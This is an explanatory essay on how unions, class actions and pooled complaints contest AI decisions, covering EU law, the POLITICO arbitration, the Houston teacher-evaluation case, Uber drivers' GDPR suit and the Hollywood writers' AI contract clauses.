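# Collective Contestation of AI Decisions: Unions, Class Actions, Ombudspersons and Pooled Complaints

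## What it means to contest an AI decision, alone or as a group

Employers, welfare agencies, insurers and schools use AI systems to decide, or help decide, whom to hire, pay, cover or pass. A person can object to such a decision alone, usually by asking the organisation to reconsider it. People can also object as a group, through a trade union, a lawsuit on behalf of many people, a complaint to an independent official, or a collection of reports about the same system. Researchers call both kinds of objection contestation.

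Suppose a 54-year-old applies for an office job and receives a rejection email within the hour. The employer screens applications with software bought from another company. The software may have misread a date on the CV and inferred six years out of work. It may have read everything correctly and found forty stronger candidates. Or it may give lower scores to people who left school before 1995, in which case many others have been rejected for the same reason. The applicant cannot tell from the email which of these happened.

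The applicant could write to the employer and demand the reasons for the decision, a review by a person, or an end to the use of the software. Any of these would be contestation, which is an explicit demand that whoever is responsible for an AI system justify, remedy or change a decision, the system or its use. The responsible party may be the developer, which built the software, or the deployer, here the employer that used it on applicants. Working out which of them to write to can be a large part of the difficulty.

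This usage follows *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 87 candidate disputes over AI and studied 43 of them. It included a case only if identifiable people had put a concrete demand to an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online discussion. An angry post about hiring software therefore does not yet count as contestation, but a letter putting a demand to the employer does, even if it is ignored, because the employer remains free to comply, bargain, deflect or refuse. The rule rests on a model of accountability from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. People who contest an AI decision claim the role of the forum, often before anyone has granted it to them.

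User feedback makes no such claim. An applicant who rates the application portal two stars out of five gives the employer information that it may use or ignore. Participation in design, as when a developer invites job seekers to workshops while it is still building the software, can prevent some harms, but Pi and colleagues point out that affected communities do not always have meaningful access to it. Applicants can also try to evade the software, for example by hiding keywords from the job advertisement in white text at the foot of the CV. Researchers call such tactics algorithmic resistance. They may well get an applicant through, but they give the employer no objection to answer, and the next applicant faces the same software.

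The comment "Your software misread my dates" is feedback when written in a survey box, but it becomes contestation in a letter that asks the employer to correct the result. Much depends on whether there is a channel, an established route by which a demand reaches someone who must, or may, act on it.

### The individual route

To appeal individually, a person has to learn that a decision has been made and that there is a way to challenge it, get an explanation good enough to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, find the route to a reviewer, and wait for a new decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, assembled this sequence from 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The reviewer may work inside the organisation that made the decision or outside it, in a tribunal, a regulator's office or a court.

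People see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it, according to research on procedural justice summarised by Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020) in *Fair and Responsible AI*. Sending every appeal to court would not work either, because software makes decisions at a scale that would overwhelm the courts. Many appeals stall before they reach a reviewer. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation. Many had found no instructions for appealing, or had appealed and received no reply.

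European Union law covers parts of the sequence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If an organisation makes such a decision with the person's consent, or because a contract requires it, the person has the right "to obtain human intervention" (quoted in Lyons and colleagues, 2021), to express a point of view and to contest the decision. But the article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a recruiter glances at the software's score before sending the email, the employer can argue that a human decided.

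Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, current to 27 July 2026, this right applies when the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not give them a right to have the decision reviewed or reversed. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it may remain overshadowed by the GDPR for that reason.

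It is debatable whether the applicant can use Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the sections of the Act that classify and regulate high-risk systems. For the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, counts employment among the fields affected. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. Until December 2027, an employer could argue that the high-risk category has no legal force, and the applicant could argue that the Act already lists which systems are high-risk.

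### What one case at a time can miss

Suppose the law worked perfectly and every applicant got an explanation and a careful human review. Eighty people apply for a job, 40 under 50 and 40 aged 50 or over. The software passes 20 of the younger applicants and 8 of the older ones on to a recruiter, so it rejects 50 per cent of the younger group and 80 per cent of the older group.

All 32 rejected older applicants appeal. The reviewer finds a gap in employment in one file, a missing certificate in another, and a covering letter that hardly mentions the job in a third. Most applications have some weakness of this kind, so the reviewer can defend each rejection in good faith without ever noticing that younger people with the same gaps and equally weak letters passed. Had the software rejected both groups at the younger group's rate, 20 older applicants would have failed instead of 32. The other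 12 lost a chance, but nobody can tell from any single file who they are.

The difference in rates does not prove discrimination. Chance would rarely produce a gap this wide, but the job might require a licence that fewer of the older applicants hold. To find out, someone has to compare the two groups, and an appeal about one file gives nobody a reason to do so. Collective contestation does, because it challenges a pattern of decisions or the system itself. It is brought by a group or on a group's behalf.

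In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on eight proposed principles for AI, including contestability. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 public responses and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeal, redress or a related term. Several respondents wanted the law to allow class actions, lawsuits in which a few named people sue for everyone in a similar position. They reasoned that an AI system is more likely to affect people as members of a group than as individuals, and that a class action is easier to afford than an individual lawsuit. Others wanted lawyers, the government or other groups to be able to contest a decision on an affected person's behalf. Victoria's information commissioner proposed giving standing to people whom an algorithm might affect in the future. Some respondents warned that bias is hard to perceive from a single case, and the Future AI Forum of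 the consultancy KPMG objected that "the onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims".

Academics and companies volunteered most of these opinions, and Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the vulnerable people whom automated decisions hit hardest are largely missing. Their example from Australia's welfare system is stronger evidence. For four years the government used an automated system, now known as robodebt, to match welfare payments against tax returns and demand repayment of supposed debts. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the government kept sending debt notices to everyone else. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after lawyers had launched a class action. Appeals can even help a faulty system survive. The AI Now Institute, a US research group that Lyons and colleagues cite, reports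 that governments have pointed to their appeals process as a reason to resist reform.

In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. Each expert sorted 40 cards naming ways to explain or challenge a decision, then discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the viewpoints of the agency and of a fictional claimant flagged by the algorithm. The experts saw individual action as a way to test whether one decision is acceptable, and collective action as the better way to challenge the system. One of them said that people who appeal want to protect their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P". Class actions came up as a way to challenge patterns of decisions, though the experts thought the EU had not explored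 that route enough. They also expected explanations and appeals to achieve little where an agency built the system to punish, aimed it mainly at vulnerable people, or obscured the way to complain. Schmude and colleagues recorded what the experts expected, but did not measure whether group challenges succeed more often.

### Why groups do not form by themselves

Even when acting together works better, people in the position of the 32 older applicants often do not do it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a challenge to the software costs €1,600 in fees and time, and fairer software would be worth €100 to each applicant in better chances next time. Together they would gain €3,200, twice the cost, but nobody will spend €1,600 alone to gain €100. If all 32 share the bill, each pays €50 and ends up €50 ahead. But anyone who contributes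 nothing while the other 31 pay ends up €100 ahead, because the software becomes fairer for everybody. When enough people reason this way, no one files a challenge. Olson thought that small groups could sometimes overcome this free-rider problem, and that large ones needed compulsion or a benefit reserved for those who join, such as the legal help a union gives its members.

Olson's argument leaves out anger and solidarity, and groups do sometimes form quickly. In one case that Pi and colleagues examine, UK students forced the withdrawal in 2020 of an algorithm that had set their A-level grades. But those students had all received their results on the same day, knew that an algorithm had produced them, and could compare grades with their classmates. Job applicants are strangers to one another, and only the employer and its supplier have the list of people the software rejected.

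Leaving is also easier than complaining. Albert Hirschman, another economist, called these two responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He observed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, may leave first. A rejected job applicant exits by applying elsewhere. The employer then gets fewer applications without learning why, and the applicant gains nothing if the next employer uses the same software. A benefit claimant cannot switch to another welfare agency. Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, two academics who responded to the Australian consultation, argued partly for this reason that government decisions call for a higher standard of review.

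Both theories assume that people know they have a grievance, but many do not. As one expert told Schmude and colleagues, "We cannot contest [if] we don't know what is used". The AI Now Institute has documented US state governments that used algorithms and failed to notify people that they had made a decision. A job applicant who assumes that a recruiter read their CV has no reason to ask for an explanation, so a right to one on request does little for them.

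### How a complaint can inform oversight

A complaint provides information about the system regardless of the outcome of the complainant's own case. Researchers who work on supervising AI have several terms for the ways someone could use that information.

An oversight signal is information about a system's behaviour that its overseers, such as the developer's engineers or a regulator's inspectors, use to detect or correct faults. If a dozen applicants over 50 complain about the same software and prompt an engineer to check how it treats school-leaving dates, their complaints are an oversight signal.

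Scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable and affordable as AI systems become more capable and more widely used. A company whose software screens a million applications a month cannot pay people to recheck them all, but each applicant knows their own case well and has a reason to examine it closely. Complaints could therefore contribute to scalable oversight by helping a small staff find the few hundred files most worth reviewing.

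A reward signal is a score that training pushes a model to increase. A developer could turn complaints into one by, for example, subtracting a point for every decision that draws a complaint, and then retrain the software to score higher. The software would shift towards decisions that draw fewer complaints. An engineer can check whether a complaint is justified before changing the software, but training on the score alone treats every complaint alike unless someone has checked them beforehand.

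## Unions: bargaining over AI at work

Unlike the 32 rejected older applicants, a union has a list of its members, money for lawyers, and an employer that the law obliges to negotiate. Dues also reduce Olson's free-rider problem, since everyone who pays them has already contributed to the next dispute. Job applicants seldom benefit, because a union bargains for people the employer has already hired. But employers also use AI to schedule, monitor, discipline and replace their staff, and a union can sometimes object to these uses before the software makes its first decision.

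### From information request to remedy

Suppose a unionised American call centre plans to buy software that scores every call and reports the lowest-scoring staff to their supervisors. The National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private employers, requires the company to bargain before it changes working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) explains in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* that the talks must reach an agreement or an impasse, the point at which more talking would be useless.

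The union would first want to know what the software does. The employer has to hand over information relevant to the bargaining, so the union could ask what lowers a score, how often the scores differ from a human listener's, and whether staff with strong accents do worse. The company may reply that the supplier's methods are confidential. A guide to bargaining over technology from the Teamsters (2018), a large American union, has a separate section on this objection.

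In the talks, the union tries to turn what it has learned into contract clauses. It might ask for 60 days' notice of any new AI tool, or for a rule that a supervisor must listen to a call before disciplining anyone over it. Once both sides sign the collective bargaining agreement, the company must follow it until it expires.

If supervisors then discipline people based on the scores alone, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the agreement. Managers hear it first, and if they reject it, the union can go to grievance arbitration. A neutral arbitrator, usually chosen and paid by both sides, hears witnesses and decides whether the employer broke the agreement. The arbitrator can typically order the company to withdraw the discipline, pay lost wages or stop the practice, and American courts rarely overturn arbitrators' decisions. But arbitrators apply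 the existing contract, so a union cannot use arbitration to gain a clause it failed to win in bargaining.

Unions can use information requests, notice and bargaining to change a tool before anyone uses it. They usually can't file a grievance until there has been a breach, and by then the tool is in use. It tends to stay in use while the case proceeds. Most American contracts forbid strikes during their term, and arbitrators generally expect staff to follow a disputed instruction and complain afterwards.

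The duty to bargain has an exception that matters for AI. According to the NLRB, an employer need not bargain over changes at the core of its "entrepreneurial control", only over their effects on staff. Two Supreme Court cases mark the boundary. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor to save labour costs. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company did not have to bargain before ending an unprofitable contract and dismissing the people who worked on it. A call centre that replaces staff with a chatbot to save wages resembles the manufacturer. If it also uses the chatbot to sell a new service, it can cite *First National Maintenance* to argue that it need not bargain over the decision.

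According to the employers' law firm Felhaber, the NLRB has not settled the question for AI layoffs, and unions have "very little leverage" when they can bargain only over effects. Employers still have a duty to bargain over those effects. In Bloomberg Law's *Case: Labor Relations/Refusal to Bargain* (2026), the NLRB held that Forepeak Steel was free to shut down its whole business but had broken the law by failing to bargain over the economic effects on its employees. Severance pay does not improve a faulty algorithm, so a union that wants a say over the tool itself does better with a contract clause that names AI.

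### The POLITICO arbitration

Journalists at POLITICO, an American political news outlet, and its sister publication E&E News won clauses on AI in their first contract, in 2024. Their union, the PEN Guild, belongs to the NewsGuild, which represents journalists across the United States. The company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). A second clause, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn't Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*, requires that when POLITICO or its employees use AI to assist "their newsgathering", the use comply with POLITICO's standards of journalistic ethics "and involve human oversight".

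In August 2024 POLITICO published AI-written summaries of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage, using a feature called Live Summaries. It used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate that October. According to the NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025), one summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars, and the feature attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union said someone had quietly removed the errors without following the usual correction procedure.

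The second product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. It generated policy reports on request for subscribers to POLITICO's professional service, each about 500 words long with a headline and citations to reporters' articles. The union found reports that treated *Roe v. Wade* as current law, although the Supreme Court overturned that abortion ruling in 2022. Other reports described the lobbying causes of groups that did not exist.

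POLITICO argued that the clauses did not cover its two tools. Workers told Frederick Reiber, a union member and doctoral student, that the company had at first called the summaries "just transcripts" and argued that the feature did not affect reporters' jobs because reporters do not transcribe speeches. The workers also said the company claimed that the journalists' contract did not apply to either tool because the technology and business side had built both (Reiber 2025, *AI in Court*).

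At the hearing on 11 July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz admitted that some of Report-Builder's output did not reflect reality. MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes him as saying, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article." But he placed the tool "outside the newsroom" because engineers had built it and editors did not review its reports, according to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), which cites the transcript obtained by Nieman Lab.

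This defence has some merit, because a clause about newsgathering does not obviously cover a report that software assembles from old articles for a paying client. But the defence would also let an employer avoid a requirement for human oversight by ensuring that nobody in the newsroom oversees the tool.

The arbitrator ruled against POLITICO on 26 November 2025. By the union's account, he found that the company had broken their agreement by introducing Live Summaries and Report-Builder without giving the union the required notice or a chance to bargain. He also found that the company had posted Live Summaries without human editing, left errors uncorrected, and put no editor in charge of checking Report-Builder's reports. He limited his criticism to these uses, writing that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

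The union made broader claims about the ruling, calling it "an important precedent for the entire U.S. news industry" and later a victory for everyone who thinks journalism "must remain in human hands". But the contract allows AI on certain conditions, and an arbitrator's decision binds only the two parties. Another arbitrator may find the reasoning persuasive or may be interpreting a contract with no AI clause. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) shows that press coverage has also relied on the union's summary of the findings. The article includes a response from POLITICO's chief executive and global editor-in-chief, who said they respected the decision but "must adapt quickly" as the industry changed.

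The two sides then negotiated over the remedy. On 22 May 2026 the union announced, in the NewsGuild's *VICTORY*, that POLITICO had agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries. The process took about 21 months, with 15 from the first grievance in August 2024 to the ruling and another six to the remedy. The union dates its grievances over both products to that August, but Report-Builder did not exist for another seven months, so the first complaint can only have concerned the convention summaries. Report-Builder still existed some 14 months after its launch, and the convention and the election were long over by the time the union won on Live Summaries.

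The remedy covers those two products. In November 2026 POLITICO began testing a service that lets subscribers use its energy reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. Chatbots will again write from reporters' work, this time in software that POLITICO does not run.

### What other newsrooms have won

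A clause like POLITICO's depends on an employer being willing to sign it. At *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, staff ratified a three-year contract by 156 votes to 4 in October 2026. Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails* reports that the contract bans realistic AI-generated images or videos for editorial use, forbids imitating employees without their consent, and lets employees take their names off AI-generated content. Union members must also take part in developing the newspaper's AI tools and in creating or checking what those tools produce, which involves the union much earlier than a grievance would.

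Unions at the newspaper chain McClatchy have had a harder time. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) follows talks in the Pacific Northwest that began in mid-2025. The company agreed not to use generative AI to interview sources or file public records requests, but it refused to ban deepfakes or adopt a policy on correcting AI errors. By January 2026 it had also crossed out a sentence requiring human direction and editorial review of AI-generated content. McClatchy sets policy for about thirty newsrooms, but their unions cannot bargain as one coalition.

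A McClatchy executive said the company would put reporters' names on AI-generated content wherever a union contract did not forbid it, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Reporters doing the same job for the company can therefore have different rights over their names, depending on their contracts. The Hollywood writers, whose contract the next section examines, had the advantage of bargaining with the major studios at once.

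### Rights that do not depend on winning a clause

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, a body that represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer may not introduce them without its agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" as "capable of", so an employer cannot avoid the rule by promising not to look at the data. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has been able to call in an expert without first proving that it needs one.

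A German works council could hold up the call centre's scoring software without waiting for a breach of contract. But it has this power only over tools that monitor workers. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer could not see what they typed, so the court found that the co-determination right over monitoring did not apply. A tool like Report-Builder, which embarrasses reporters without monitoring them, might well fall outside the rule too. German law also limits works councils' rights in publishing companies.

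The EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers the about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives how automated systems monitor and make decisions about them. Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate the effects of those decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part, and only a human may suspend or close an account. Article 11 lets a worker demand an explanation and a review. The platform then has two weeks to reply, and if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

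Article 13 comes closest to bargaining. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce an automated system or change it substantially, but the final decision remains with the platform. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay for an expert to help the representatives. Article 20 requires platforms to let workers contact one another privately and securely, because organising is so difficult for people who never meet.

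A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, on the eve of the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. In the other 23 countries, a courier generally cannot use the directive itself against a private platform that has closed their account, and has to rely on older national law or the GDPR.

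### Two cases without a bargaining table

Texas law forbids most public employers, including school districts, from signing collective bargaining agreements. The Houston teachers' union therefore had no contract to enforce when the school district began using a statistical system to evaluate teachers. The system, EVAAS, came from the software company SAS. It compared pupils' test results with the results it predicted for them and attributed the difference to the teacher. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but they could not check the calculations, which SAS treated as a trade secret.

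The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued in 2014, arguing among other things that the district was depriving teachers of their jobs without due process, which the US Constitution guarantees to many public employees. In May 2017 a federal judge let that claim go to trial but dismissed others. He thought the district was wrong to base such serious decisions on scores that nobody affected could verify, and that the proper remedy would be to end that policy while letting SAS keep its trade secrets.

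The case also showed a limit of individual appeals. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. Even a teacher who proved an error would therefore have kept the wrong score. Under the October 2017 settlement, which applied to the whole system, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores as long as teachers could not verify the scores. No court ruled that the scores were wrong, and employees of a private company could not have used the same constitutional argument.

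Drivers working with the British-based App Drivers and Couriers Union took Uber and the taxi app Ola to court in Amsterdam. They relied from the start on individual rights under the GDPR, demanding their data and an explanation of automated decisions. Some had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed those cases, which would have put them outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions.

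On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in closing accounts. The same reasoning could count against an employer whose recruiter merely glances at a score before rejecting an applicant. The court also refused to let Uber and Ola use trade secrecy as a blanket reason for withholding explanations. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

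The Houston case was plainly collective contestation, since the union challenged a system and the settlement restricted its use for every teacher. The Amsterdam case is borderline. Each driver asked for their own data, and any explanation a driver won covered only that driver. The case was collective because of the union's organising and because the union could compare many drivers' records, for example to check whether pay varied between people doing the same work. Drivers who use FairFare, a tool described later, pool their records without going to court first.

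### Who has a union, and what it bargains for

Most American workers cannot take any of the steps in the call-centre example. In 2025, 14.7 million wage and salary workers, or 10.0 per cent, were union members, down from 20.1 per cent in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026) puts the share at 5.9 per cent in the private sector and 32.9 per cent in the public sector.

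The Union Advocate's *Despite tough climate for organizing, unions notched gains in 2025* (2026) reports that unions represent 16.5 million workers, about 1.8 million more than belong to them. Union contracts cover these 1.8 million people although they have not joined, and those who pay the union nothing are Olson's free riders.

Employers argue that where unions have power, bargaining delays tools that work. David Walton, a lawyer who represents management, told a congressional committee in February 2026 that AI had become "mission-critical infrastructure" in American workplaces. His *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace* (2026) presents adoption as an economic imperative. On this view, a company that must wait for a union falls behind rivals that don't have to. POLITICO's leaders similarly told staff that new AI products were already competing for its readers. LRI Online's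 *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?*, written for employers, accuses nurses' unions of presenting their own demands as concern for patients.

Unions reply that they want to control AI, not abolish it. "We're not anti-AI," the PEN Guild's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, said before the hearing, and a McClatchy union steward called the demands there realistic. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, questions whether speed helps at all. In an interview quoted in *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* (Tameez, 2026), he says publishers should stop leaning into a "very unpopular thing that people say is bad for society" and invest in human reporters.

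At POLITICO, sixty days' notice and a round of bargaining might have caught Report-Builder's errors before any subscriber read them, and would very likely have taken less time than the dispute that followed. Employers' complaint about delay is stronger in the McClatchy talks, which had already lasted more than half a year when the company crossed out the human-review sentence. Still, the law does not give unions a permanent veto, since an employer that bargains in good faith to a genuine impasse can usually put its final offer into effect. None of this shows how often bargaining delays useful tools or stops bad ones.

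In the POLITICO dispute, unusually, reporters and readers wanted the same thing. The errors misled readers, and the citations attributed claims to reporters who had never made them. The union's lawyer, Amos Laor, therefore called newsroom ethics "an integral part" of journalists' labour rights. But readers had no part in the negotiations, and the announced remedy offered nothing to subscribers who had relied on a false report.

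If Report-Builder had been accurate and cheap, subscribers might have welcomed it while reporters feared for their jobs. Nurses and patients could divide in the same way over software that reads scans well. The POLITICO contract's notice clause depends on a tool's effect on job duties and the risk of layoffs, not on its accuracy, so the company would not have to warn the union about an error-prone tool that left everybody's work unchanged.

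## The Hollywood writers' AI provisions

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), an alliance of an eastern and a western union, represents film and television writers across the United States. It bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement, sets minimum fees for each kind of writing and rules for deciding who receives on-screen writing credit. Since 2023 it has also contained an article on generative AI.

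OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months before the writers' previous contract expired on 1 May 2023. The Guild proposed that AI should not write or rewrite scripts or count as source material, and that nobody should train AI on its members' work. By the Guild's account, the studios rejected the proposal and offered an annual meeting about new technology. The writers went on strike the day after the contract expired. Susan Schurman, a labour scholar at Rutgers University, thought pay from streaming was in many ways the main issue until AI came up (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract*). During the strike, AI grew from what Fortune (2023) called a "seemingly lesser demand" into the issue that resonated most. After 148 days, the studios conceded much of what the Guild wanted on scripts and source material, but not the ban on training.

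### What the 2023 clauses forbid and permit

Article 72 of the contract defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content. The full text, reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), excludes "traditional AI" from that definition, such as visual-effects software and programs with "operational and analytical functions". A program that ranks submitted scripts by their likely box office would probably count as analytical, so Article 72 would not help writers whose scripts it ranked low. They would be in much the same position as the rejected job applicant.

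The two sides agreed that AI of either kind is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and that nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, stories and similar work. This clause is a definition rather than a ban, although the Guild's summary words it as "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". A studio cannot treat software as a writer under the contract, but it may generate as many scripts as it likes, and Article 72 does not expressly forbid it to film one that no person wrote. The studio might not own the copyright in such a script, because American copyright law requires a human author. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing AI scripts that stayed in a studio's files, but would be more likely to notice a finished film with no writer's name on it.

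Source material is existing work, such as a novel, on which a writer bases a script. It can reduce the writer's credit, because someone else supplied the story. Under Article 72, AI-generated text that a studio gives to a writer does not count as source material when the Guild decides credits, or as "assigned material" when the studio works out the fee. The rule covers only text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". A studio might therefore publish an AI-generated novel online and then commission a script based on it. The companies promised not to publish or exploit AI text in order to evade the rule, but to enforce that promise the Guild would have to notice the novel, suspect its origin and show why the studio published it.

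A studio must also tell the writer that the text came from AI. The Guild's summary applies this duty to "any materials given to the writer", but the contract applies it only when the company instructs the writer to use the AI text as the basis for a script. An executive who sends a writer AI-generated notes on a draft could argue that the notes are not the basis for a script. Breaches of this clause are the hardest for writers to detect, because they may be unable to tell whether a person wrote a draft, and the people who could tell them work for the studio. WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for members updated in November 2026, asks anyone who has received AI-generated material at work to contact the union.

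Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. The official text from the WGA (2023) lets the company refuse, for instance because AI might weaken its copyright. The company has to detect unauthorized use itself, and it may find it difficult to know what a writer does at home. The company cannot require writers, as a condition of employment, to use a program like ChatGPT that would write literary material. It can still require programs that write nothing, such as plagiarism detectors. A writer who is ordered to use ChatGPT knows about the breach at once, but it would be harder to prove a case against a producer who merely hinted that faster writers get more work.

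The new contract does not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, although Schurman told Carpenter that it prevents them from using writers to "train AI". Both sides called the law uncertain and reserved their rights, so they can still dispute whether training on scripts in which Guild members kept certain rights requires permission. Detecting such training depends largely on AI developers, which seldom publish lists of what they trained on. The Guild's western branch has backed federal and Californian bills that would require them to disclose it.

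The final clause requires each company to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss the company's current and planned uses of AI in film production. The companies can insist on confidentiality. The Guild also keeps its right under federal labour law to demand information it needs to enforce the article. That right may be more useful than the meetings if a company says little at them.

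### One AI draft, two writers

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a complete screenplay for a heist film and hires a writer, Alice, to rewrite it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the minimum fee is $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. If another person had written the draft, the studio could pay Alice $40,000. Because AI wrote it, the studio owes her at least what it would have owed if she had started from a blank page, which is $100,000 plus a supplement that the contract provides for screenplays written without assigned material.

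In 2026 the contract added a rate for "page-one" rewrites, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an assigned screenplay. The minimum on a high-budget film is $57,500. The studio probably could not pay Alice that rate either, because an AI draft is not assigned material.

The studio must tell Alice that the draft came from AI. The draft cannot reduce her credit or disqualify her from "separated rights", which the contract reserves for writers of original material. These rights can include payments for sequels. If the studio then hires Ben to rewrite Alice's version, it may pay him the ordinary rewrite fee, since a person wrote the script he is rewriting. The Guild must consider Alice's screenplay when it decides Ben's credit. The contract contains almost exactly this example, so studios have little room to dispute the result.

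Now suppose the studio tells Alice that a former employee wrote the draft, and pays her $40,000. She has lost at least $60,000 without knowing it. If the studio makes the film, it must send its proposed credits to the Guild and to every participating writer. Alice might then ask why the supposed author of the first draft is missing. In a dispute over credits, the studio must also hand over the participants' drafts and any source material. But many screenplays never become films, so they have no credits to dispute. If Alice does find out, the Guild can take the underpayment to grievance arbitration, the procedure that POLITICO's journalists used.

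If Alice instead writes the screenplay herself, using ChatGPT with the studio's consent, her script is still literary material. She keeps the full fee, however much time the software saved her.

### What the writers added in 2026

The next negotiations, in 2026, were much calmer. In 2023 the Guild had accused the studios of refusing to discuss serious AI protections. This time the companies "came ready to talk on day one", according to John August, a co-chair of the Guild's negotiating committee, in TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. The two sides reached a tentative deal in early April after about three weeks. On 24 April the WGA (2026) announced that members had ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38 per cent. The deal runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030.

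The Guild put most of its effort into its health fund, which had suffered from rising medical costs and a shortage of work. In its summary, the WGA projects at least $321 million in additional contributions over the contract's four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. In its answers to members' questions, the WGA says it accepted a four-year term, instead of the three years usual for film and television contracts, to get those increases.

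The 2023 AI clauses all remain in force, with one addition. The memorandum of agreement published by the WGA (2026) requires a company to notify the Guild in writing if it licenses literary material covered by the contract as training data for generative AI. The duty applies only if the licensee is a "non-affiliated third party", pays for the licence, and is training a publicly available commercial system to create new outputs.

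Under these conditions, a studio need not notify the Guild if it trains its own model on its scripts or pays a supplier to build a private tool for its staff. The wording would also allow Amazon, which owns both a film studio and an AI business, to pass scripts from one to the other without giving notice. The clause gives no protection against a developer that copies scripts without a licence.

Once it has received notice, the Guild can request a meeting, again under confidentiality, to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", but this gives writers no new right to be paid. The duty to give notice arises when a company "grants" a licence, and the memorandum sets no deadline, so the Guild may hear about a deal only after the studio has signed it. The memorandum exempts another new clause, on who may request rewrites, from grievance arbitration, but it does not exempt the AI notice,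 so the Guild could presumably take a studio to arbitration for failing to give it.

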